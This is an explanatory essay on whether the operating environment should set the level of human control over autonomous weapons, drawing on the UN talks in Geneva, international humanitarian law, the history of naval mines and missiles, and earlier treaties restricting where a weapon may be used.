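# Human control over autonomous weapons: whether the operating environment should set the level, and the objection from proliferation

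## What human control over an autonomous weapon means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces already use such weapons, mostly against missiles, radars and warships. Governments discussing these weapons at the United Nations broadly accept that people must keep some part in their use. They disagree about how much control that requires, when people have to exercise it, and whether either should depend on where the weapon operates.

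A frigate could release an anti-ship weapon over open water, far from any shipping lane. The weapon would fly to a search area, scan for the radar signature of one class of enemy destroyer and strike the first match. The frigate could also release the same weapon, with the same software and warhead, against the same class of destroyer a few kilometres outside a busy port used by ferries, tankers and fishing boats. Nobody on the frigate could watch the weapon or call it back in either case. Some people would accept the open-water launch and reject the one near the port, because there is almost nobody to hit by mistake on the open sea. Others think that is the wrong way to decide, or doubt that a weapon approved for empty water will stay there. There is also no sharp line between the two settings. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment*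 (2015), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes most of the ocean as empty but its most strategic parts, such as the Red Sea, as crowded or contested.

Much of the diplomacy takes place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It has 128 parties, including all the major military powers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained in a May 2025 briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, that the group must formulate its proposals "by consensus", so one objector can block a text that everyone else supports. CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that opposition from large arms producers, including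 the United States and Russia, weakened the outcome of the convention's review conference in November 2026.

### From activation to strike

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the group's chair revises as the talks go on, gives the group's working definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The definition covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Despite the word "lethal", it includes systems that only damage objects.

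States have disagreed over whether the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the word "identify". An earlier draft had only "select and engage". Varella's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* (2025) records that, at an online consultation in May 2025, the United States asked to restore "identify", partly because old contact mines, which explode when something touches them, identify nothing and would then fall outside the definition. Austria replied that four of the five loitering munitions (flying bombs that circle until they find a target) in the chair's own background paper would fall outside it too. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair restored the word and addressed the worry about narrowing the definition by adding that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person has set the parameters of its targets. The International Committee of the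 Red Cross (ICRC) keeps the broader "select and engage" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) and counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

Under either definition, the weapon's user does not choose the individual target. The anti-ship weapon illustrates what the user knows at each step.

Long before launch, engineers write a target profile, the set of sensor readings that will trigger a strike: a shape, a radar or infrared signature, a speed, a heading. The officers who will use the weapon should know what the profile contains and how the weapon performed in tests. At this stage, they know only the type of ship it is meant to strike. During planning, the commander chooses a search area and a time limit based on the latest reports of enemy positions and civilian traffic. Knowledge of the surroundings is most accurate at this point, but it starts to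 go out of date immediately.

At activation, the commander knows roughly that the weapon will strike something matching the profile, somewhere inside the box, within the next two hours. The commander does not know which ship it will strike, exactly when or where, or what will be alongside. The ships move during the search. If the weapon has a working data link, an officer may learn of a change and act on it. Without a link, the frigate's crew may hear over the radio that a ferry has strayed into the box but be unable to act on it. The weapon strikes when its sensor readings match the profile, which settles the exact target, time and place without any person having confirmed them.

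The law attaches its main duties to "attacks", so when an attack begins determines when someone has to perform those duties. On one interpretation, the attack starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, puts the start at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile. The ICRC takes the same position, partly because no human intervenes after activation, so a human can assess legality only beforehand. The commander therefore has to be satisfied that every strike that could happen, across the whole area and period, would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

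### What the law asks the commander to judge

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. The relevant rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also considers them customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack and forbids indiscriminate attacks, including any attack with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Article 51(5)(b) contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks that can be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

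Article 57, on precautions, opens with a duty of constant care to spare civilians, which covers all military operations, not only attacks. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, describes constant care as an obligation of conduct that runs through planning and execution and grows with the risk to civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

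The wording is slightly weaker at sea, where Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable" precautions instead of "all feasible" ones. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, notes this difference. UNIDIR considered it beyond dispute that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply at sea, but found comparatively little treaty law on how to apply them.

Some of the commander's judgements will still hold when the weapon arrives. A destroyer is a military objective by its nature, and that will not change during the flight. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, location or purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. A merchant ship carrying troops raises the same difficulty. The status of people changes fastest,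 since a combatant who surrenders or collapses from a wound gains protection within seconds.

An assessment of proportionality is more likely to change than one of distinction, even when the target is a warship. The expected harm depends on who is near the destroyer at impact, and a ferry can come close within minutes. The expected advantage can also disappear if another ship has already crippled the destroyer or the fighting has stopped. The duty to cancel an attack has little effect unless somebody can learn of the change and act on it. The ICRC holds that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

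Boulanin and colleagues found that experts disagree about whether a better machine could make these judgements itself. Some see only a technical limit, and expect that users will need to control weapons less during an attack as the weapons become more sophisticated. Others hold that IHL requires people to make value judgements whatever the machine can do, because no formula determines how much civilian harm a given advantage justifies. In practice, both groups asked for the same three kinds of control as a minimum: over the weapon's settings, over the environment in which it operates, and through a person's interaction with it during use.

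### Direct control, indirect control and control over effects

Direct control means that a person approves, supervises or can stop the weapon while it selects and engages targets. For example, a warship's close-in weapon system is a rapid-firing gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but an operator supervises it and can stop the engagement.

Indirect control means that people constrain the weapon beforehand. The GGE's draft lists the usual constraints: types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. The Mark 60 Captor, a tethered anti-submarine torpedo, was controlled this way. Its users loaded it with target signatures before laying it and never updated them. It stayed dormant until something with a matching signature passed, then attacked without human involvement.

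The boundary between direct and indirect control is unclear. Human Rights Watch (2025) complained that the chair's background paper implied that a "kill switch" was direct control and a pre-set parameter indirect control, without explaining whether the terms covered anything else. In den Bosch asked whether an operator who takes the device out of its box has intervened, and answered "Probably not". Boulanin and colleagues class a weapon as remote-controlled rather than autonomous if a person really chooses every target, but regard it as an autonomous weapon in disguise if that person merely rubber-stamps the computer's proposals.

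Direct control is not always stronger than limits set in advance. Human Rights Watch observed that a stop button is useful only if the operator has enough time to press it. People are also poor at watching machines that usually work. Boulanin and colleagues cite the American Patriot air-defence system, which was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. The officer in charge described supervising it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A tight limit on where and how long a weapon can operate might protect civilians better than a tired supervisor.

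A person can control the weapon itself or its effects. At the May 2025 consultation the ICRC argued that people need not have direct physical control of the weapon at all times, as long as they keep control over its effects. Robotic sentry guns are an example of control over the weapon itself. Boulanin and colleagues reported in 2020 that when such a gun detected a target, it handed over to a command centre, where a person decided whether to fire. Air-defence units control the effects when they use radar and radio to warn civilian aircraft and ships out of the area, which leaves fewer civilians at risk without changing the weapon.

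Control over a weapon and control over its effects do not always go together. An officer with a live video link to the anti-ship weapon near the port has close control over the weapon but may still be unable to keep the blast away from a ferry. Over empty water, an officer with no link may have a fair idea of everything the weapon could harm. Much of the appeal of the open sea as a setting for autonomous weapons is that control over effects could make up for missing control over the weapon.

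Control also differs from human judgement, which is the decision that a particular use of force is lawful and justified in its circumstances. Control is the means of making the weapon's effects follow that decision. Britain and Australia made roughly this distinction in the consultation that Varella recorded. Australia and the United States added that IHL contains no separate requirement of human control, only duties that control helps people to meet. Britain agreed but called control essential to compliance, and Austria thought the idea was already close to what Article 57 says about cancelling attacks.

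### The context of use

The GGE's draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a human role whose form varies with the context of use. Ireland, France and Brazil each told the consultation what they thought the context included. Their lists overlap with the one in Boulanin and colleagues, and together they come to this:

- The operational environment, meaning the physical place and who and what is in it, how quickly that changes, and whether anyone can keep civilians out.
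- The type of target. An incoming missile has no crew and no civilian double, whereas a truck has plenty of doubles.
- The mission, which settles what a strike is supposed to achieve and how long that will remain worth achieving.
- Duration and area. The longer the weapon stays active and the further it ranges, the more can change after activation.
- The weapon's own capabilities, above all how reliably it tells targets from other things, and whether its users can predict what it will do. Software that goes on learning after activation makes prediction much harder.

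Boulanin and colleagues also count the people involved, with their training and workload.

The environment is one factor in this list, and the others can outweigh it. If the anti-ship weapon over open water were active for three months instead of two hours, or its target profile were widened from one class of destroyer to any large vessel, the commander could no longer say with much confidence what it would hit, even though the sea was as empty as before. Conversely, a warship anchored in the port could run its close-in gun against incoming missiles for a few minutes while a trained operator watched. Falling debris and stray rounds would still be a danger, but the commander would know far more about what the gun would shoot at than an officer who left an anti-ship weapon active at sea for three months would know about its targets.

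### Two ways to relate context and control

On one view, the level of control depends on the context of use, so the commander decides how closely a person must supervise the weapon by considering the surroundings, the target, the mission and the weapon itself. Ireland took this approach in May 2025 when it said that a weapon might need less direct control on the open sea than in a city.

The judgement-first view, which Human Rights Watch put forward at the same meeting, starts from the judgement that a person must exercise over the use of force. On this view, a context is acceptable only if a person can exercise that judgement in it.

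## Weapons left to find their own targets at sea, 1907 to the 1990s

Navies have left weapons unattended at sea for more than a century, and that history can be used to test the claim that open water makes this safer. The oldest such weapon in that history is the automatic contact mine. UNIDIR places it at the lowest end of the autonomy spectrum because, once a crew has laid it, nobody controls where it is, when it explodes or which ship sets it off. States wrote treaty rules for contact mines in 1907, after a war in which hundreds drifted out to sea.

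### Mines adrift off the Chinese coast

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both sides mined the approaches to Port Arthur, a Russian naval base in northern China. A US Navy memorandum, enclosed with the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906), estimated that 3,000 to 5,000 mines were anchored around the harbour entrance and for some miles outside it. The mooring chains corroded or wore through, especially in winter storms. If a chain broke close to the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout could see it in calm weather, but if it broke near the seabed, the weight of the chain held the mine just below the surface, out of sight.

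Ships reported 100 to 150 drifting mines to harbour masters along the coast, which the memorandum called a small percentage of those adrift. In September 1905 an American squadron passed the Shantung Promontory safely. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course struck a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people. The memorandum lists 19 ships destroyed by drifting mines between 1904 and 1906, sailing under Chinese, Japanese, British, German, Russian and American flags.

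China reported a much higher toll at the 1907 peace conference in The Hague. According to the conference record, quoted in *Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (Higgins, 1909), the Chinese delegate said that "from five to six hundred" Chinese civilians had died and that fishing boats, junks and sampans had gone down with all hands. This was China's own estimate, and the delegate added that the details had never reached the West. The American list can't be used to check it, since a sampan lost with everyone aboard would probably not have appeared there.

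Captain Ottley, a British naval delegate, pointed out that comparatively few ships used the China Seas. He said the same mines at the entrance to the Baltic or in the Strait of Dover would have caused a series of catastrophes. His argument about traffic was reasonable, and governments that favour looser control on the open sea rely on it today. But light traffic had not made the China Seas safe, and many of the mines had moved from where the two navies laid them.

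### Hague Convention VIII

The conference responded with Hague Convention VIII, on automatic submarine contact mines. Article 1 of the text published by the State Department contains three prohibitions.

The first covers unanchored mines, which float free from the start. A navy may lay them only if they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Britain had proposed a complete ban, but Italy wanted to keep the weapon because a weak ship could drop such mines in the path of a stronger pursuer. Britain accepted a time limit instead. One suggestion was to build mines that slowly let in water and sank. Admiral Siegel of Germany objected that a one-hour limit was useless to a fleeing force. UNIDIR describes the limit as a way to ensure a minimum level of control. The crew knows when the danger will end, even though nobody can steer the mine.

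The second prohibition addresses what had happened off Port Arthur by requiring anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose. The rule lets a mine that stays on its mooring remain live indefinitely. Article 3 adds weaker duties. Belligerents must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time. If they stop watching a minefield, they must announce the danger zone, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit".

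The third prohibition requires torpedoes to become harmless when they miss, so that a spent torpedo does not become a floating mine.

The convention does not cover observation mines, which an operator on shore fires through an electric cable. Ottley told the conference that nobody could object to those. In today's terms, the delegates limited unsupervised mines and saw no need to restrict those under direct control.

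These three prohibitions limit how long a weapon stays dangerous and what it can do after it breaks loose or misses. They apply equally in empty and crowded water, so an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour in the middle of the Pacific as well as in the English Channel.

Britain's draft also limited where navies could lay mines, confining them to the territorial waters of the warring states, extended to ten miles off naval ports. Germany wanted to allow mines throughout the "theatre of war", which it defined to include waters where fighting might occur because enemy forces were approaching. Siegel argued that a defender had to lay mines near a blockading squadron, which might be 20 miles or more offshore. A rule against laying anchored mines outside territorial waters passed in committee by 15 votes to 11, with 10 abstentions and 8 delegations absent. The committee then decided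 to keep only provisions that more than half of all delegations had supported, so it dropped the rule. A Colombian proposal to allow anchored mines only in defence of a state's own coast won by 16 votes to 15 but failed the same test.

Only Article 2 survived from these attempts. It forbids laying mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping", and Higgins noted that a belligerent could evade it by claiming another purpose. Sir Ernest Satow, for Britain, protested after the final vote that navies could still lay anchored mines wherever they chose, including on the high seas.

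Britain's proposal would have kept unattended weapons off the high seas, because neutral ships had an equal right to use those waters, and allowed the weapons close to the coasts of the countries at war. Satow called the high seas "a great international highway". Some states now propose the reverse, seeing the high seas as the place where an autonomous weapon is least likely to hurt a bystander. Both descriptions can be accurate, depending on the place and time.

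### The rules in the two world wars

The convention had weaknesses that mattered as soon as a large war began. Article 6 required states with non-compliant mines to convert them "as soon as possible". Satow proposed deadlines of one year for unanchored mines and three for anchored ones, but only 17 of the 44 delegations voted for them.

Article 7 weakened the convention more by applying it only when every belligerent in a war was a party. Russia and Montenegro, both at war by August 1914, had not signed it. Bulgaria, which joined the war in 1915, had signed, but Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the Dutch government's record of the parties, shows no Bulgarian ratification. The convention therefore did not formally bind anyone in the First World War, and it has not strictly applied in any war since.

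Both sides mined the open sea. In 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway to shut in German submarines. Even if the convention had applied, it would not have forbidden a minefield there. Early in the Second World War, Germany used magnetic mines, which explode when a ship's magnetic field disturbs them. The convention mentions only contact mines, so its wording did not cover these.

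Many lawyers now regard the rules as part of customary law, and some extend them to magnetic and other newer mines. But the two wars are poor evidence on whether time limits protect civilian ships, because the treaty never bound all the navies that were fighting.

### Missiles that home on the ship they find

The anti-ship missiles of the 1980s flew towards a target's expected position, switched on a small radar near the end of the flight, and homed on a ship that the radar found. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, a 2021 paper from the American think tank CNAS, classes fire-and-forget weapons as semi-autonomous when a person selects the target before launch. Most missiles of this kind therefore fall outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon. They are still relevant to the dispute over human control because nobody supervises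 the missile when its radar locks onto a ship.

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine aircraft fired French-made Exocet missiles at a British naval force. The missiles sank the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which *The Only Missile Attack on the Modern US Navy*, a Military.com article, describes as a supply ship. In the usual account, decoys drew the missiles away from a warship, and their radars then found the larger vessel behind it. Even if that is right, the sinking is weak evidence of danger to civilians, because the *Atlantic Conveyor*, though built as a merchant ship, was carrying helicopters and stores for the British forces, which made it a military objective. The case does show that a radar seeker could lock onto a ship that nobody had aimed at.

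On 12 December 1988, an American F/A-18 from the carrier *Constellation* fired a Harpoon missile without an explosive warhead at an old hulk in the Navy's Pacific Missile Range, northwest of Hawaii. The missile struck the *Jagvivek*, a civilian Indian freighter bound for Singapore, and killed one crewman. The Navy said the freighter had come close enough for the missile's seeker to home in on it instead of the target (Deseret News, *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1*, 1988).

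The Navy had taken the precautions people usually mean when they call the open sea a controlled setting. It had closed the area to shipping, issued a notice four days earlier and broadcast radio warnings. A Navy spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), that surveying the area before firing was standard practice, though an inquiry had not yet established whether anyone had done so that day. The aircraft had fired from beyond visual range of both ships. The freighter's captain, P.M. Mirchandani, said the missile range had given him a course to steer and told him he was clear of the danger area 40 minutes before the impact.

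Whichever side was right about the course, the people responsible for the launch did not know that a freighter lay near the missile's path. The seeker homed on a ship, as it was designed to do. There was almost no other traffic, but a single vessel in the wrong place was enough to cause a death. A commander comparing the open sea with a busy strait would need an accident rate, which cannot be calculated from this one accident without a count of similar launches that ended safely.

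### A target that moves during the flight

The Tomahawk anti-ship missile came closer to a true autonomous weapon. The U.S. Naval Institute, an association of naval professionals, gives its range as several hundred miles and says it entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a technical reference page, describes its radar guidance as closely resembling the Harpoon's. The Navy had therefore put a similar seeker on a missile that flew several times as far.

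The longer flight gave the target more time to move. If a missile flies 250 nautical miles at 500 knots, a warship at 30 knots can travel 15 nautical miles in any direction before it arrives. The target could then be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. Doubling the flight time quadruples that area, and an old sighting report makes it larger still. According to CNAS, if the missile found nothing at the end of its outward flight, it began a radar search pattern sized to cover the distance the target could have moved since launch. The radar might detect another ship in the circle first, so the risk to bystanders depended on traffic as well as the size of the circle.

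The Navy never used the missile in combat. Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM*, an enthusiasts' page, dates its withdrawal to 1994 and records that the Navy converted the missiles for attacks on land. The Soviet fleet, the missile's main intended target, had ceased to be a threat by then, and CNAS does not say that the Navy gave up the weapon because it might hit the wrong ship.

CNAS does give a reason for the rejection of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which the United States designed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt missile launchers on land. It could fly up to 70 miles and search a box of 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, particularly as the search area or flight time grew. A data link would have reduced the risk, but it would have raised the cost and given an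 enemy something to attack. The United States accepted a searching missile at sea but rejected one on land, which fits the view that the environment matters. However, the stated objection was to search area and flight time, which had also been the difficulty with the Tomahawk.

### A mine that listened for submarines

The Mark 60 Captor, a torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water, is the clearest case of an autonomous weapon entering service at sea without much controversy. The US Navy fielded it in 1979. Its upward-facing sonar listened for submarines and filtered out surface ships.

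CNAS judges that the risk of an unintended attack was extremely low. There were no civilian objects in the undersea area where the mine operated, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and kept out. *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (Sparrow and Lucas, 2016) likewise describes legitimate commercial traffic beneath the sea as virtually nonexistent. UNIDIR suggests that the lack of concern about human control may also have been because the weapon stayed where its crew had put it until it attacked.

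Of the weapons in this record, Captor best supports the idea that an autonomous weapon can be acceptable in a suitable setting, but its acceptability also depended on its design. Cargo ships could pass directly overhead, and the sonar's narrow target profile protected them. The low estimate of risk is also based on the design rather than on wartime use, because the war with the Soviet Union for which the Navy built Captor never came.

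### Newer sensors and longer missions

The seekers of the 1980s are a poor guide to how often a current missile would mistake a freighter for a warship. A weapon with a narrow target profile might not have attacked the *Jagvivek*. Data links also help with moving targets. Naval Gazing's blog post *Tomahawk Part 4* describes a plan to restore the Tomahawk's anti-ship role by adding a seeker to a model that already had a link. An officer could then update the target's position during the missile's flight, which would shrink the area it had to search, provided the link survived jamming.

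Radio barely works underwater, so better sensors do less to keep a person informed there. Sparrow and Lucas compare an autonomous torpedo to a "swimming" mine and expect navies to connect large arrays of sensors to a few armed underwater vehicles waiting nearby. Such a vehicle could hold its position, whereas a mine drifts if its chain breaks. It could also stay on station far longer than a missile can fly, and UNIDIR warns that a conflict might end while a weapon out of contact is still on its mission. The mines from Port Arthur were still sinking ships in 1906, the year after Russia and Japan made peace.

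## Earlier treaties that allowed a weapon in some places and not in others

On land, governments have several times tried to protect civilians by keeping a weapon out of the places where they live and allowing it elsewhere. People who would relax control over autonomous weapons in unpopulated settings can cite these rules as a normal part of the law of war. Critics can answer that two of the restricted weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, were later banned entirely.

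### Incendiary weapons

Protocol III of the CCW, adopted in 1980, covers incendiary weapons such as napalm and flamethrowers, which it defines as munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. It lets armies burn military targets, with limits that depend on whether civilians are nearby. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (2008), which recommended that the United States join, aircraft may never drop incendiaries on a military target inside a concentration of civilians. Ground forces may fire them at such a target if it is clearly separated from the civilians and they take all feasible precautions to confine the fire. Attacking civilians themselves with incendiaries is unlawful everywhere.

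The best evidence for the protocol is that nobody has recently repeated the bombing of Tokyo in 1945, when American incendiaries killed about 100,000 people. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Incendiary Weapons Need for Stronger Law and a New Forum* (2025) credits public outrage and changes in the law for the absence of large incendiary airstrikes. That may be right, but air forces also acquired bombs accurate enough to destroy a factory without burning the district around it, so their interest in firebombing might have faded anyway.

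Smaller attacks have continued. Human Rights Watch (2022) documented at least 40 attacks in Ukraine that year with ground-launched incendiaries, which fall under the looser rule. *Uncontrolled Burn* (Docherty, 2026) describes 23 verified Israeli uses of white phosphorus in southern Lebanon between March and May 2026. White phosphorus catches fire in air and burns people as napalm does, but armies generally design white phosphorus munitions to make smoke or light, which puts them outside the definition of incendiary weapons. The Pentagon told the Senate committee that the negotiators never meant to include them.

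These failures have different causes. Even a ban on all incendiaries would have missed white phosphorus if it had used the same definition. Other attacks broke the existing rule. In November 2024 a drone dropped two improvised incendiaries on ambulances parked at a cancer hospital in the Ukrainian city of Kherson. The Harvard clinic attributes the attack to Russia, which is a party to the protocol. Only the looser rule for ground-launched weapons leaves the attacker to judge whether a target near civilians is separate enough from them to attack with incendiaries.

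The United States joined in 2009 but reserved the right to use incendiaries among civilians when this "would cause fewer casualties and/or less collateral damage than alternative weapons". It was thinking of stores of chemical or biological agents, which an intense fire might destroy but an ordinary bomb might scatter over a nearby town. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Incendiary-Weapons Policy Rebuffed* reports that other governments objected. The example is a problem for any rule based only on place, because following the rule could kill more people than breaking it, but the reservation also lets the attacker decide when the rule stops applying.

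Nothing has replaced Protocol III, which had 117 parties in October 2025. Ten states proposed informal consultations on it in 2024, but Russia blocked them, as it had blocked similar proposals since 2021.

### Anti-personnel mines

The 1980 protocol on landmines, Protocol II, also distinguished between populated and other areas. Article 4, as published by the ICRC, forbade armies to lay mines by hand in a city, town or village unless ground fighting was under way there or appeared imminent. Even without fighting, an army could mine a town if it placed the mines close to an enemy military objective or protected civilians with measures such as fences, sentries and warning signs. The protocol set no comparable restriction for open country.

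According to the Senate committee, it was clear by the early 1990s that the protocol could not deal with the humanitarian crisis that indiscriminate mine-laying had caused over the previous decade. A mine laid in an empty field is still there when the farmer comes back, so the soldier laying it can tell little from the surroundings about who will step on it. However, the protocol applied almost only to wars between states, while badly mined countries such as Angola and Mozambique were fighting civil wars. Much of the harm therefore happened where the limit on where mines could be laid did not legally apply, so that harm is not evidence that the limit failed.

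States amended the protocol in 1996 and extended it to civil wars. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must now destroy themselves, and a back-up feature must disable any that don't. Armies must record their minefields and deal with them promptly once the fighting ends. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines without a self-destruct mechanism must stay inside a marked, guarded and fenced area. Negotiators added these limits on design and duration much as the Hague conference did for sea mines in 1907.

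Many governments thought this was still too weak. In 1997 they agreed on the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines anywhere. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

### The Korean Peninsula exception

Good Morning America reports that in 2014 President Obama barred American forces from using landmines anywhere except the Korean Peninsula, where South Korea relies on minefields to defend against an invasion from the North. He also ordered the destruction of mines not needed for that defense. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* points out that the United States had already turned the mines in Korea over to South Korean forces, so the exception mostly preserved an American option to use more mines there.

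President Trump cancelled the limit in January 2020. The White House said the limit could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". Regional commanders could now authorise mines outside Korea in exceptional circumstances. The Biden administration went back to the Korea-only rule on 21 June 2022 (Roque, 2022, *US rolls back more permissive 2020 anti-personnel landmine policy*). Two years later it approved a transfer of anti-personnel mines for Ukraine's army to lay, although American forces still could not lay them outside Korea. An issue brief from FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, calls the transfer a breach of the administration's own 2022 policy.

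The Department of War (2025), the Trump administration's new name for the Pentagon, dropped the Korean limit again on 2 December 2025. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review within 90 days and wrote that the new policy should contain "no geographic limits". Under the interim policy, commanders' limits depend on "specific operational contexts" and appear in the rules of engagement, the instructions that tell troops when they may use force. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons use similar language, but here an appeal to context replaced a fixed limit. Outsiders will also find the new limits harder to check, because governments rarely publish their rules of engagement in full.

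Each time the White House has changed parties since 2014, the new president has therefore reversed the rule within about three years. This is poor evidence about treaties, since a president can cancel a policy with a signature and might have cancelled a total ban just as easily. A limit on how long mines stay active did survive both of Trump's reversals. The 2020 policy allowed only mines that stop working by themselves, and the 2025 policy requires every activated mine to destroy itself within 30 days. This limit restricted commanders less than a limit on where they could lay mines.

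### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that open in the air and scatter bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. In 2000, after NATO's air war over Kosovo, the ICRC called for a ban on using them against military targets in or near concentrations of civilians. CCW members instead adopted Protocol V in 2003, which deals mainly with clearing up munitions after a war. In September 2006, US senators Dianne Feinstein and Patrick Leahy proposed withholding money for cluster munitions unless the rules of engagement kept them away from populated areas. The Senate rejected the proposal 70 to 30.

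Governments then negotiated a total ban outside the CCW, the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which opened for signature in Oslo on 3 December 2008. A few weeks earlier, the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and Finland had pushed for a rival CCW protocol. According to Human Rights Watch's *Move by US, Others to Support Cluster Munitions Fails* (2008), the protocol would have allowed the use of all existing types of cluster munition for up to 20 years. The CCW's November 2008 session ended without agreement, and members kept negotiating until their review conference in November 2011 failed to adopt a protocol.

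The ban had 112 parties by July 2026, but several of the largest users and producers stayed out. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* argues for a CCW agreement that would apply the ordinary duties of combatants and require designs that do less unintended harm. It quotes Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, who said in 2009 that the ban could not fully protect American security interests.

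Cluster munitions are a weaker precedent against context-based limits than critics of such limits might suppose. No treaty confining the weapons to unpopulated areas took effect, so the ban did not replace a rule that had failed in practice. The main argument against such a rule was that unexploded bomblets endanger people who return to an area after the attack.

### Schelling on "some" and "none"

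The economist Thomas Schelling gave a general reason to prefer total bans. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked how enemies who cannot negotiate openly still manage to limit a war. Each has to guess which limit the other will recognise. Two people face a similar problem if they must agree how to divide $100 without talking. An even split stands out, so each can expect the other to choose it.

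Schelling concluded that a tacit limit has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. His main example was poison gas, which the European armies did not use against each other in the Second World War. "No gas" was unambiguous, while allowing "some gas" would have raised "complicated questions of how much, where, under what circumstances". An army might have used gas only in defence, or only after a warning. Either limit might have been sensible, but the enemy would have had to guess which one applied, and one wrong guess could have ended all restraint.

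Protocol III has the problem that Schelling described. If a rocket starts a fire on the edge of a Ukrainian town, an investigator has to establish whether the rocket was designed primarily to set fires or cause burns, whether the people nearby were a concentration of civilians, whether the target was clearly separated from them, and whether the attacker took feasible precautions. Under a ban on all incendiaries, the investigator would only have to answer the first question. Governments can also disagree about what separation means. France declared, in a statement recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, that either distance or a physical barrier would count.

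Schelling thought that some limits of place could hold. In the Korean War, the surrounding sea and the river on the northern border helped to keep the fighting on the peninsula. "Except at the water's edge, all movement is a matter of degree," he wrote. On that reasoning, a rule that allowed an autonomous weapon only at sea would be easier to maintain than one that allowed it wherever civilians were few. But the coastline is the wrong boundary for protecting civilians, because the rule would still allow a frigate to launch an autonomous anti-ship weapon beside a busy port.

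Clarity was not enough to preserve the Korea-only limit on mines either. The location of the Korean Peninsula is clear, yet the second version of the limit lasted less than three and a half years. The gas limit was also backed by the threat of retaliation. Schelling called the understanding on gas "voluntary and reciprocal" in a later book, *Arms and Influence*, in a passage reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*. But no enemy had promised to hold back its own mines in return for American restraint outside Korea.

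### Places from which states keep a weapon out

Some treaties that restrict weapons by location have lasted for decades. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests below 60°S, and gives members' observers access to any station at any time. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Regional treaties keep nuclear weapons out of Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. No member is confirmed to have stationed a forbidden weapon in any of these areas.

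The boundaries of the treaty zones have caused some argument. Britain's Ministry of Defence acknowledged in 2003 that ships in the 1982 Falklands task force had carried nuclear depth charges into the South Atlantic. It denied any breach of the Latin American treaty, because the ships had stayed outside the islands' territorial waters.

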